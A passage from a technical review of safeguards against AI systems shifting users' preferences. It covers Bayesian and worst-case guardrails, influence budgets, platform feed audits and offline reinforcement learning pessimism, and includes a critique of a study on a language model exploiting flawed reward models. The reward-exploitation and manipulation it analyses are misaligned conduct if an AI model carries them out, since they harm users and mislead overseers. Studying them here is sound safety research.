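Cohen and Hutter's agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a human or a policy that designers already know to be safe. It does so when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero and the agent would otherwise freeze. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero, provided the true world is among the agent's models. They give no bound on how long either takes.

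Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before, such as a catastrophe nobody has thought to describe. Take such an event E, and let $\mu_E$ be a doom model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If the agent's set of models is rich enough to include $\mu_E$ with prior weight $w(\mu_E)$, then

$$\Pr(\text{the agent never causes } E \text{ for the first time})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

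Until E happens, the doom model predicts every observation as well as the true model does, so no evidence can count against it. If β is high enough to keep the doom model in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

The doom model is the kind of far-fetched model that makes a worst-case penalty forbid everything. Cohen and Hutter want such models in the set and rely on the mentor to keep the agent useful. Keeping them there requires a very high threshold, β. If the doom model has a prior weight of 0.001, β must be at least 0.99995 for the theorem to give 95% assurance. The theorem also covers only the first occurrence, so it gives no assurance once the agent's history contains the kind of manipulation that designers want to avoid. And the agent is an ideal that can be computed only when its set of models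 is very simple.

### When the true model is the one left out

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) shows the drawbacks of a cut-off more exactly. It uses a set of plausible theories to bound the probability that an action causes harm. For a preference-shift penalty, harm could mean a shift above some size. A theory stays in the set if its current weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all theories at least as plausible, itself included. For M1 to M4, the ratios of these two weights are 1, 0.375, 0.16 and 0.05, so an α of 0.1 drops only M4. A guardrail then blocks any action for which at least one remaining theory predicts a probability of harm above a limit C.

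Their theorem says that if

$$\alpha<\delta\times(\text{prior weight of the true theory})$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest prediction in the set. This works because evidence rarely turns strongly against a true theory. The chance that its weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ.

If M4 is true and its prior weight was 0.05, any α that drops it at the outset is above 0.05, so the condition would require δ to be above 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The cut-off that lets the assistant speak therefore removes the protection in the case where speaking does harm. If instead all four models started at 0.25 and the data brought M4 down to 0.05, an α of 0.06 drops M4 and still leaves a guarantee, with a confidence of about 76%. Dropping a model is therefore much safer when evidence has lowered its weight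 than when its prior weight was already low.

With preferences, though, the data may never show which model is right. If two user models predict the same clicks, more click data won't change their relative weight, even if they disagree about how far people's preferences moved. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem with records of harm. As long as the recording works, no observation can distinguish the theory that predicts actual harm from the theory that predicts recorded harm, so they suggest setting α low enough to keep both.

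Dropping M4 is also a mistake if the weights represent shares of users rather than uncertainty about which model is right. If 5% of users respond as M4 predicts, a 95% cut-off leaves out the people who most need protection. An assistant that tracked each person separately could do better. If someone's behaviour is ten times as likely under M4 as under the other models, M4's weight for that person rises from 5% to 34%. No reasonable cut-off would then drop M4, and the assistant would stop making suggestions to that person while still making them to others.

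Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with ten options. An agent had to learn from noisy rewards which features of the options were valuable, and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The threshold represents a conflict between profit and safety. Across 10,000 games of up to 25 choices each, a guardrail with α near 0 blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α near 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed much like averaging the predictions of all theories.

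Although a guardrail with a large α overestimated the risk of many milder actions, it usually underestimated the risk of actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, a further fault that the averages did not show. The limit C also applies to each choice separately, while the risk accumulates over many choices. If every choice carried a 10% risk of death, an agent would have a 93% chance of dying within 25 choices, so a per-message limit could be far too loose for an assistant that talks to somebody every day.

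The authors list excessive caution as an open problem, since some simple theory may fit any amount of data and still imply that harmless actions are harmful. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, citing earlier work by Cohen and Hutter.

### Breaking ties between worst-case policies

A less drastic change is to keep the set and the worst-case rule, and use the other models only to break ties between policies that are equally good in the worst case. In *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) say that one policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. A policy is best-effort if no other policy strictly dominates it. They prove that s-rectangular sets always have a policy that is both best-effort and optimal in the worst case, and their algorithm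 finds one with little more computation than ordinary robust planning.

Their example has a poor state with a reward of 0 and a good state with a reward of 1. From the poor state, one action leads to the good state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case, ξ is 0, so the system stays in the poor state and every policy earns 0. A worst-case rule therefore ranks the two actions equally. The second action is better for every other value of ξ, so only the policy that always takes it is best-effort.

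This refinement does not make the system choose the single suggestion, because with M1 to M4 doing nothing is the only worst-case optimum and there is no tie to break. If M4 had given the suggestion a penalty of exactly 3, its worst-case score would have been 0, the same as for doing nothing. The best-effort criterion would then have chosen the suggestion, because it scores better than doing nothing under the other three models. Ties are most likely when the system's actions make no difference in the worst model, but in M4 they do make a difference.

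### Influence budgets

A cap on influence leaves room to act if designers set it high enough. In the worked example, the largest predicted shift beyond the baseline is 4 for a single suggestion and 8 for pushing. A cap of at least 4 but less than 8 therefore allows the suggestion and rules out pushing, even with all four models in the set. The worst-case penalty ruled out the suggestion because a shift of 4 outweighed a benefit of 3, but a cap limits the shift regardless of the benefit.

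Kanwal and Tran turn the cap into a budget over time. With $\Delta_t$ as the distance from the baseline at step t, their limits on the total and on any single step are

$$\Delta_t=d\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_t\le B,\qquad \Delta_t\le\delta_{\max}$$

They leave the distance d and both limits to designers. Where nobody can observe preferences, they suggest comparing the choices people would make in one fixed situation.

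A lasting change uses some of the budget at every step. With B = 10, a lasting shift of 1 unit exhausts the budget after ten steps. From then on, the system can comply only if the person's preferences return to the baseline. That could give it a reason to undo changes the person is happy with, like the agent that puts the vase back on the conveyor belt.

Kanwal and Tran describe $\delta_{\max}$ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits the distance from the baseline at each moment. A gap of 1 that opened overnight counts the same as one that grew over a year. A speed limit would have to restrict how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

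The formula also averages preferences before measuring the distance, so opposite shifts in different people cancel and use none of the budget. Measuring each person's distance before averaging would fix this. A separate budget for each person would also protect a suggestible minority.

Even a well-measured budget depends on what designers count as normal development. According to the paper, a no-intervention baseline works for preventing manipulation but fails where existing preferences involve addiction or violence, because preserving someone's agency may then require changing their course.

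### Auditing the feed instead of the user

The audit that Cen and Shah (2021) propose in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media* needs no user models. An auditor runs the platform's algorithm on two sets of inputs, such as two profiles that differ only in political leaning, and gets two feeds of m items each. The auditor assumes that each feed is a random sample from a distribution of content with r unknown parameters, such as its average political slant, and estimates those parameters from each feed. If the estimates are $\tilde\theta$ and $\tilde\theta'$, the platform fails when

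$$(\tilde\theta-\tilde\theta')^{\top}I(\tilde\theta)\,(\tilde\theta-\tilde\theta')\;\ge\;\frac{2}{m}\,\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon)$$

Here, I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one item reveals about the parameters. The number ε is the rate of false alarms the auditor accepts, and $\chi^2_r(1-\epsilon)$ is the value that a chi-squared variable with r degrees of freedom exceeds with probability ε. Suppose slant is the only parameter, items vary around their average slant with a standard deviation of 1, and each feed has 100 items. With ε at 5%, the platform fails if the two average slants differ by about 0.28 or more.

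To detect preference shifts, an auditor would compare a person's feed with a baseline feed. In *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing*, Huleihel and Refael (2024) trace this idea to an early version of Cen and Shah's paper. They also describe later work that defines the baseline as what a user would see without filtering.

The audit does not depend on how users think because the platform's inputs affect a user's decisions only through the feed. The decisions therefore contain no information about the inputs that isn't already in the feed, and a test of the decisions can't identify the inputs better than the best test of the feed itself. If the best possible test cannot tell two feeds apart, no test of any user's decisions can, however gullible the user is. Cen and Shah compare their estimator to the "most gullible user", whose beliefs follow the feed as closely as possible.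 In effect, the audit covers the worst case over all user models without specifying any of them.

However, feeds that a test cannot confidently tell apart can still have quite different effects. In the example with 100 items, two feeds whose true average slants differ by 0.28 pass the audit about half the time. A user might decide according to whether the average slant of the 100 items they see is above or below the midpoint between those true averages. That user would decide one way 92% of the time with one feed and 8% with the other. An auditor who drew 10,000 items from each feed could detect a difference of about 0.03. At that difference, the same user, still seeing 100 items, would decide that way roughly 55% of the time with one feed and 45% with the other. To protect the most sensitive people, the audit needs far more data than a person sees.

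The formal guarantee also depends on large samples. Cen and Shah prove that the false-alarm rate stays below ε as the number of items grows without limit, assuming that items are drawn independently from a fixed, well-behaved distribution. In that limit, their test is also the best unbiased one if there is a single parameter, but only an approximation if there are several.

The audit is strict because it covers every conceivable user. Anyone can tell a suggestion from silence, so an assistant compared with inaction would fail as soon as it suggested anything. For feeds, the audit leaves room to act because the auditor chooses which inputs and which features of the content to compare. A regulator could check health advice but not sports coverage, though the audit would then miss any manipulation through sports coverage.

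Varied content gives the platform even more room, because it makes a difference in averages harder to detect. If the standard deviation of slant rises from 1 to 2, the two averages can differ by 0.55 before the platform fails. Cen and Shah see this as an advantage because it encourages platforms to show people several viewpoints. They also prove that under some conditions a platform can pass without losing any reward. But it could also be a loophole for preference shifts, because under the mere-exposure rule a person's expected shift depends only on the average item. A platform could double the shift it causes and still pass by making the feed more varied.

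The audit doesn't account for change over time either. Suppose a platform slants a feed of 100 items by 0.1 every day. Each daily audit has only about an 11% chance of catching it. The platform would easily fail a test on all 10,000 items from 100 days, because the slant would be more than three times the test's tolerance, but by then the person would have had 100 days of slanted content.

Huleihel and Refael object that an uncooperative platform could comply only on the day of the test. They also argue that the most gullible user may be unrealistically gullible, which would cause too many false alarms and leave ordinary people no room to change their minds gradually. Their objection that fake accounts could pose as extremely gullible users and fool the auditor seems weaker, because the audit uses no data from real accounts.

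Their alternative follows feeds over time, assuming each item depends on the one before it. It compares the filtered feeds with reference feeds and adds up the differences across users, so no single hypothetical person determines the result. This method allows gradual change but brings back the problem of averages, because a platform that pushed only the two most suggestible users in every hundred would barely change the total.

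## Offline reinforcement learning experiments: how pessimism about learned models compares

In offline reinforcement learning, a policy has to learn from a fixed log of past behaviour. Since about 2020, researchers have tested many ways to stop such policies from exploiting faulty models, mostly on simulated robots. They usually use pessimism, which values a policy by a low estimate of its return wherever the data leave the model uncertain. A worst-case manipulation penalty uses the same max-min reasoning, but it guards against influence on people's preferences rather than low returns, so the two can favour opposite policies on a real platform.

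### How a policy exploits a learned model

In model-based offline learning, developers fit a dynamics model to the log and train the policy in it. In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) point out that such a model gets less accurate further from the logged behaviour, and that a policy trained in the ordinary way may exploit the regions where the model is wrong.

Suppose one logged action is worth 1, and the model estimates it correctly. Another hundred actions, each worth 0, never appear in the log, and the model's estimates of them are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of those hundred estimates will be about 2.5, so the policy picks that action and gets 0. An agent that could act in the world would try the action, see the result and correct its model, but an offline agent can't collect new data, so the error remains.

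Yu and colleagues start from an exact formula for the damage. Let $\hat P$ be the learned dynamics and P the true ones. Then

$$R(\pi,\hat P)-R(\pi,P)=\gamma\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,G(s,a)$$

where ρ(s,a) is the discounted number of times the policy visits a state and action in the learned model. G(s,a) is the error in the value of the next state: the average true value of the states the model predicts, minus the average true value of the states that really follow. An error does no harm if the policy never goes there. Training, though, steers the policy towards places where G is large and positive, since those raise the predicted return.

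### MOPO: a charge for uncertainty

MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, subtracts a charge from the reward at every step:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

Here u(s,a) must be at least as large as the model's error in predicting what follows action a in state s. If u is an upper bound on the L1 distance between the predicted and true next-state probabilities, and rewards lie between −r_max and r_max, then setting λ to γ r_max/(1 − γ) guarantees that the penalised return never exceeds the true return, so the policy maximises a lower bound on the true return.

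With γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, that value of λ is 9, which is harsh. In the earlier example of an L1 ball, 50 observations gave a radius of 0.51, so the penalty would be about 4.6 per step, when no step can earn more than 1. If every action were equally uncertain, the penalty would lower every policy's score by the same amount and not change their ranking. But the penalty for an action with 5,000 observations would be only about 0.5, and the difference would usually be enough to favour the more familiar action.

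The lower bound leads to a guarantee about the chosen policy $\hat\pi$. Let ε(π) be the discounted total of u that a policy π meets in the learned model. Then, for every π,

$$R(\hat\pi,P)\;\ge\;R(\pi,P)-2\lambda\,\varepsilon(\pi)$$

So the resulting policy is nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is accurate, but the guarantee is weak when the comparison is with an excellent policy that goes where the model is poor.

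In practice nobody knows the model's true error. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO relies on heuristics computed from an ensemble, and that its inventors tried only one, the largest amount of noise that any member predicts. Predicted noise is different from ignorance, because a coin toss is noisy however much data a model has seen. The textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes u in methods of this kind as disagreement between ensemble members, which measures uncertainty due to limited data. Both versions are in use, and the difference between them matters when the model is predicting a person.

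### MOReL: a cliff at the edge of the data

*MOReL* (2020) replaces the penalty with a hard boundary between known and unknown state-action pairs, based on how accurate the model is for each pair. If the policy reaches an unknown pair, the simulation moves to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave, and the policy receives a reward of −κ. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the practical version trains an ensemble of models and treats a pair as unknown when any two members' predictions differ by more than a threshold.

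If a route has one unfamiliar step before it returns to familiar ground and a large reward, a policy under MOPO can take a penalty for that step and continue, while under MOReL it halts. Yu and colleagues call this a possible advantage of MOPO's penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) describe a different advantage of MOReL's hard stop in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*. It allows simulated futures of up to 500 steps, whereas MOPO typically limits them to between one and five. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off simulated futures in the same way, but without the large negative reward.

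*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL both assume the reward function is known. With a manipulation penalty, the reward includes the preference shift, which is the part designers know least about.

### RAMBO and ARMOR: a model that works against the policy

According to Ni and colleagues, RAMBO keeps training the model while it trains the policy, and pushes the model towards predictions that lower the policy's value. It does this without a separate measure of uncertainty. The model must still fit the logged data, so its predictions can be pessimistic only where the data don't rule that out.

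ARMOR also uses an adversarial model, but it compares the new policy with a reference policy, which could be the one that produced the log. The adversarial model is chosen to minimize the new policy's gain over the reference. ARMOR thus applies the comparison in Petrik and colleagues' baseline-regret rule to learned models.

Comparing policies with a reference policy can change which one is chosen. Suppose there are two plausible models. A new policy earns 4 under the first and −6 under the second, the reference earns 3 and −7, and a third policy earns −5 under both. Plain pessimism picks the third policy because its worst return is the highest. ARMOR's rule picks the new policy because it earns 1 more than the reference under both models, while the third policy earns 8 less than the reference under the first.

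### Planning over a confidence set

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, analyse the pure max-min approach. Their algorithm fits the most likely model to the log, keeps every candidate model whose predictions on the logged pairs are close to that model's, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return over the set. A variant instead keeps the models that fit the log nearly as well as the best one, which gives a set like the likelihood regions described earlier.

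The main theorem concerns data that cover only part of the world. In this literature, "coverage" means that the log contains the situations a policy would encounter. This section calls that "data coverage" to distinguish it from the condition that the ambiguity set contains the true dynamics.

The core of the proof has three steps. Let π* be any policy we want to match, and let $\underline R(\pi)$ be a policy's worst return over the set.

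1. If the set contains the true model, the chosen policy's true return is at least $\underline R(\hat\pi)$.
2. The algorithm chose $\hat\pi$ because its worst return was highest, so $\underline R(\hat\pi)\ge\underline R(\pi^*)$.
3. The chosen policy therefore falls short of π* by at most $R(\pi^*,P)-\underline R(\pi^*)$, the amount by which pessimism underrates π*.

The log only needs to be informative about π*. The models can predict the consequences of other policies badly, because pessimism keeps the algorithm from overrating those policies. Ordinary training lacks this protection, and several earlier guarantees needed data on everything any policy might do.

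To turn this into a number, Uehara and Sun define a coefficient C. For each candidate model, take its mean squared error over the situations π* would meet and divide by its mean squared error over the log. C is the largest such ratio. With n logged steps and $|\mathcal P|$ candidate models, the shortfall is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{c_3}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(c_2|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}}$$

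where c₂ and c₃ are constants. C is never larger than the greatest ratio between how often π* uses a state and action and how often the log contains it. If π* spends 10% of its time on something that makes up 0.1% of the log, C could be as high as 100, and the bound would then need a hundred times as much data as it would with C = 1. Long horizons are even more expensive. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 100, and it takes 10,000 times as much data to bring it back down.

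In the feed example, the platform had always raised the political share and the tailoring together. For a policy that raises only the political share, C is therefore infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee, even if the platform could observe how much people like politics. The theorem still guarantees a policy about as good as raising both.

The theorem also assumes that the true dynamics are among the candidates. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) lists offline learning with a wrong class of models as a poorly understood problem. An expert who leaves a psychological mechanism out of the models creates this problem. Steier also advises against deploying a policy when data coverage is poor, and no recommender is likely to have adequate coverage for preferences.

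### The ambiguity set behind each method

Most of these algorithms never write down a set of models. Ni and colleagues work out, in an appendix, which set each family implies.

| Family | Example | Models the adversary may use |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with logged actions | BCQ, which learns values without a dynamics model | Exact agreement with the log on logged pairs. Elsewhere, any reward down to −r_max, followed by a state with no exit |
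| Adversarial model | RAMBO | Any model whose average distance from the fitted one, over the log, is below a limit |
| Charge for uncertainty | MOPO, MOReL | Any model, at a price that rises with its distance from the truth in the situations the policy visits |

With r_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, the set in the first row gives every unlogged action a value of −10, the lowest possible. The data neither support nor contradict a model this pessimistic.

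If the second row's limit on average total variation distance is 0.02, the adversary can choose a model that differs completely from the fitted model on 2% of the logged cases and matches it on the rest. For user models, this means the set can include models with a suggestible minority that the fitted model missed. The limit doesn't apply outside the log, so designers need another restriction there.

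For the third row, Ni and colleagues let the adversary choose the next-state distribution m that minimises the expected value of the next state, V, plus α times the KL divergence from the true distribution m*. The minimum has the same kind of exponential form as the dual formula for a KL ball, and for large α it is approximately

$$\mathbb E_{m^*}[V]-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\mathrm{Var}_{m^*}[V]$$

The adversary's effect thus amounts to a penalty on variance, much like MOPO's. The similarity is only approximate, because the variance here comes from randomness in the true environment, while the spread of an ensemble reflects both that randomness and a lack of knowledge about the environment. Ni and colleagues call the ensemble version a practical surrogate.

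The formula also penalizes variation in the value of the next state, whereas MOPO and MOReL respond to uncertainty about which state comes next. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism-Modulated Dynamics Belief* (Guo, Shao and Geng, 2022) gives this as one reason why the practical methods become too cautious. Models may predict different next states for an action even when all those states are equally good. Similarly, user models could differ harmlessly about which recipe a cook will open next, while all predicting that the cook's tastes will stay the same.

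Guo and colleagues also object that the result of a robust MDP depends on a single bad model. Their alternative draws N models at random from a distribution of plausible ones and uses the k-th worst. With N = 10, k = 2 and the weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 for M1 to M4 from the earlier discussion of cut-offs, the single suggestion scores about 1.7 on average, pushing scores 0.3 and silence scores 0. The assistant therefore makes the suggestion even though M4 is still among the plausible models, which gives people like M4 weaker protection. The method also draws new models at every step, so it produces composite people, as rectangular sets do.

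### Doing without pessimism

Pessimism looked essential after MOPO beat the best earlier methods in 2020 and RAMBO and others followed. Other methods now score higher. On the 12 walking and running datasets of D4RL, the standard benchmark, MOPO averages 70.3 and RAMBO 68.9. The best pessimistic method in Ni and colleagues' comparison averages 83.6, and their own method, NEUBAY, which has no penalty, averages 80.1.

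NEUBAY treats the ensemble as a set of guesses about the world and maximises the average return over them. Its policy has a memory, so it can work out during use which guess is right. Ni and colleagues give the example of a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The logged data comes only from the first machine, which pays out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty never leaves that machine. An agent without a penalty briefly tries the second machine, then commits to whichever seems better. If the second machine pays out 80% of the time, the agent with the penalty misses about 30 payouts. If it pays out only 20% of the time, the agent without the penalty loses about three payouts by trying it for ten rounds.

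NEUBAY had the best average score on seven of 33 datasets, and three of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the leading methods on 10 of the 18 datasets where the logged behaviour was poor or moderately varied, but on only 3 of the 15 where it was narrow but of reasonable quality. Its average was below that of the best pessimistic method on all four benchmarks, and the gap was widest on a set of mazes, at 28.8 against 64.9.

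Ni and colleagues then added an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY. The table gives average scores for different penalty weights (higher is better). The last two rows leave out tasks on which the method scored zero.

| Benchmark | No charge | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL walking and running | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
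| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which weakens this evidence against pessimism. The penalty also helped on some tasks. On one hopping dataset, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The best weight varied by task, and designers could not know it without trying the policy out.

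NEUBAY also guards against model error, by ending a simulated future when the ensemble disagrees more than it ever does on the log. After that point, the algorithm has to rely on its own estimate of future value, which tends to be too high. A longer simulation gives that estimate less weight. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. When Ni and colleagues cut the simulations off sooner, at a level of disagreement that a tenth of the log exceeds, the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to 22.5. So a method can control overestimation without penalising uncertainty, for example by using long simulations.

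The slot-machine example is less reassuring for a system that influences people. The curious agent learns by trying the unknown option and seeing the payout. An assistant would have to try an unfamiliar kind of influence on a person, and it would not see the resulting preference shift. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalties where safety is critical.

### What pessimism did to a recommender

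In *Alleviating Matthew Effect of Offline Reinforcement Learning in Interactive Recommendation*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested MOPO on video recommendations. They were concerned about the Matthew effect, in which popular content gets more exposure because it is already popular. Popular categories appear often in the log, so the user model's predictions about them have low uncertainty. MOPO's uncertainty penalty therefore falls mainly on the other categories.

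Gao and colleagues built two test environments from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. In KuaiRec, 1,411 people had watched all 3,327 videos in the test set, so the researchers could look up how each person responded to any recommendation. A separate log of 12.5 million interactions was used for training. For KuaiRand, the platform had inserted nearly 1.2 million random recommendations, covering about 7,600 videos, into the feeds of 27,285 people. The researchers used the responses to these recommendations to estimate how each person would respond to the other videos. In both environments, a simulated user quit when a recommendation repeated a category from the last four rounds, and sessions lasted at most 30 rounds.

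All the model-based recommenders trained against the same user model. MBPO had no penalty, and MOPO penalised uncertainty. DORL, the researchers' own method, also penalised uncertainty, as well as situations in which earlier recommenders had shown people only a narrow range of items, because little is known about what people wanted there.

| Data | Method | Total reward | Reward per round | Rounds | Share from dominant categories |
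|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec | MBPO | 12.0 | 0.77 | 15.6 | 36% |
| KuaiRec | MOPO | 11.4 | 0.89 | 12.8 | 48% |
| KuaiRec | DORL | 20.5 | 0.77 | 26.7 | 38% |
| KuaiRand | MBPO | 10.9 | 0.43 | 25.3 | 31% |
| KuaiRand | MOPO | 10.9 | 0.44 | 25.0 | 34% |
| KuaiRand | DORL | 11.9 | 0.43 | 27.6 | 30% |

On KuaiRec, pessimism made each recommendation more successful but the selection narrower. Both effects grew when Gao and colleagues raised the weight of the penalty. Users then quit sooner, which cancelled the gain. Total reward fell from 12.0 to 11.4, but this drop is well within the variation between results, and on KuaiRand pessimism made almost no difference. The dominant categories cover 80% of the items in the training data, so even the pessimistic recommender chose them less often than they appear in the log.

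DORL's large win on KuaiRec is partly due to the quit rule, which the researchers designed to penalize repetition. They justify the rule with two much larger logs, one of videos and one of music. Among people with similar activity levels, those who saw more repetition on a given day were generally less likely to return the next day. This is a correlation, and bored or habitual users might differ in other ways.

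The user model in this study keeps each person's interests fixed, so the experiment cannot test whether pessimism changes preferences. But it does show that pessimism narrows recommendations towards popular categories. Under the mere-exposure rule, this narrowing would shift people's preferences further towards those categories. Pessimism about clicks could therefore increase the shift that a manipulation penalty is meant to prevent.

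### Does caution at the start make later exploitation worse?

Platforms usually keep adjusting a system after they have trained it offline and deployed it. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more cautious offline training can make this later stage more dangerous. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers at three levels of conservatism, where a higher level ties the model more closely to its original behaviour. They then trained each version further against three small learned reward models, while checking its true accuracy on school mathematics problems.

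The damage measure adds up the periods when the learned reward, relative to its starting value, exceeded true accuracy. It was 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism, 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest. If this pattern held generally, designers could not assume that a policy that starts close to the data will resist a flawed reward later.

The evidence is weak. Three numbers fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six, so the paper's claim of statistical significance at the 5% level cannot be right. The gap between learned reward and accuracy was negative most of the time, and the damage measure ignores those periods. In the least conservative run, the gap fell as low as minus three million, which suggests the calculation divided by a starting value close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues also used the same conservatism setting to scale a penalty in the later stage,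 so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the cautious start.

Their explanation is also doubtful. They argue that conservative training narrows the range of the model's answers and so pushes it towards blind spots in the reward models. But the measured variety of answers was almost identical at all three levels of conservatism, and the most conservative version's answers became slightly more varied during the later stage. The proof in their appendix shows variety rising with conservatism, which is the opposite of what it is meant to prove. The possibility deserves a better experiment, ideally one with a learned user model, which this study did not have.

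### Uncertain is not the same as manipulative

Offline pessimism and a worst-case manipulation penalty can start from the same set of user models and still discourage different actions, because pessimism is based on how low the return could be and the penalty on how far the person could move from the baseline.

Suppose all four user models predict that pushing shifts a person's preferences by 8 units beyond the baseline and earns a high return. An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement between the models would be zero, while the worst-case manipulation penalty would be 8. Now suppose someone asks for help with a knitting pattern that appears nowhere in the log. The models may disagree widely about what the person will click next, so MOPO penalizes the action and MOReL may forbid it. The manipulation penalty is still zero if every model predicts that the person's preferences won't change.

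Designers cannot get a manipulation penalty by relabelling the uncertainty term in an existing offline method. They would have to penalize preference shift in the objective and have the adversary maximize that penalty, as RAMBO's adversary minimizes the return.

### Retreating to the log or to the baseline

Under uncertainty, offline methods fall back on behaviour in the log, while a manipulation penalty falls back on the baseline. The two have the same effect if the log came from a system that mostly left people alone. But most platforms' logs come from earlier recommenders that maximised engagement, so offline methods would fall back on that behaviour instead.

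If an old assistant always pushed, its log contains plenty of data on what people click after being pushed and none on the alternatives. In the worked example, silence, a single suggestion and pushing have benefits of 0, 3 and 5, and their worst penalties over M1 to M4 are 0, 4 and 8. An offline method that penalizes any action missing from the log would penalize silence and the single suggestion, but would leave pushing unpenalized.

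| Action | Offline charge of 2 alone | Manipulation penalty alone | Both, charge of 2 | Both, charge of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | −2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| A: suggest once | 1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
| B: push repeatedly | 5 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The manipulation penalty alone keeps the assistant silent, and adding an offline charge of 2 doesn't change this. With a charge of 4, the assistant pushes. The extra caution about the model makes the assistant more manipulative because the charge penalizes silence, which the data covers poorly. A designer who wanted both kinds of caution would have to exempt silence, the baseline, from the offline charge or collect data on it.

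The random-feed baseline of Carroll and colleagues raises the same difficulty, since few platforms have ever run a random feed. The KuaiRand dataset is a partial exception, but its random videos were scattered through ordinary feeds, so they show what people would click but not how their tastes would change if they saw only random videos.

In one respect the manipulation penalty needs less data. Uehara and Sun's argument shows that the chosen policy falls short of π* by at most the amount that pessimism underrates π*. If π* is inaction and its benefit is known, pessimism does not underrate it, because its penalty is zero under every user model. The chosen policy therefore does at least as well as inaction, even if the log contains no inaction, provided the ambiguity set contains the true model.

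### Checking the result

Offline reinforcement learning researchers can test whether their caution worked by running the finished policy in the real environment and measuring its return. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to training for real robots, where a fall is clear evidence of failure. Gao and colleagues could look up how people had responded to the recommended videos.

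Researchers use the true environment to tune these methods as well as to test them. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each dataset by the policy's performance in the true environment, which they describe as common practice. Pessimistic methods depend on the same kind of tuning for their good scores. Designers can't check a latent preference shift against a true answer, so they would have to choose the weight of the penalty and the width of the set of models without the feedback that made offline pessimism work.

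The right amount of pessimism also depends on whether the task will change. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), optimistic policies adapted better to new tasks, while pessimistic ones did better when the task stayed the same. The paper proposes preparing a range of policies and choosing between them during use, based on the rewards they earn. A platform that did this with engagement as the reward, without measuring preference shifts, would tend to select whichever policy got the most engagement, even if it did so by changing people's preferences.

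### A possible incentive to make people predictable

Pessimism about return could itself encourage influence. This is an inference from how the penalties work, and none of the experiments above tested it. A system penalized for uncertainty can reduce the penalty by avoiding people and situations that are hard to predict, or by making them easier to predict.

In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users' reliability, β, is 1 near 80° on the circle of preferences and 4 at 270°. Suppose a feed contains equal amounts of the content that suits a person perfectly and the content that suits them least, with engagements of 1 and −1. At β = 1, average engagement is 0.76 and its variance is 0.42. At β = 4, the average is almost 1 and the variance almost zero. A recommender therefore gains 0.24 per step by moving someone from 80° to 270°. If the variance is subtracted from its reward, it gains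 0.66, nearly three times as much.

The effect depends on what the penalty measures. MOPO's original heuristic and the one Gao and colleagues used both penalise predicted noise, which includes the ordinary unpredictability of human choices. A penalty for ensemble disagreement would shrink as data accumulated, and would instead favour moving people towards tastes that are common in the log. Either penalty might also discourage moving people in the first place, if the move passed through situations missing from the log. Researchers could test this in Carroll and colleagues' simulation by training one recommender with an uncertainty penalty and one without, then comparing where their users' preferences end up.
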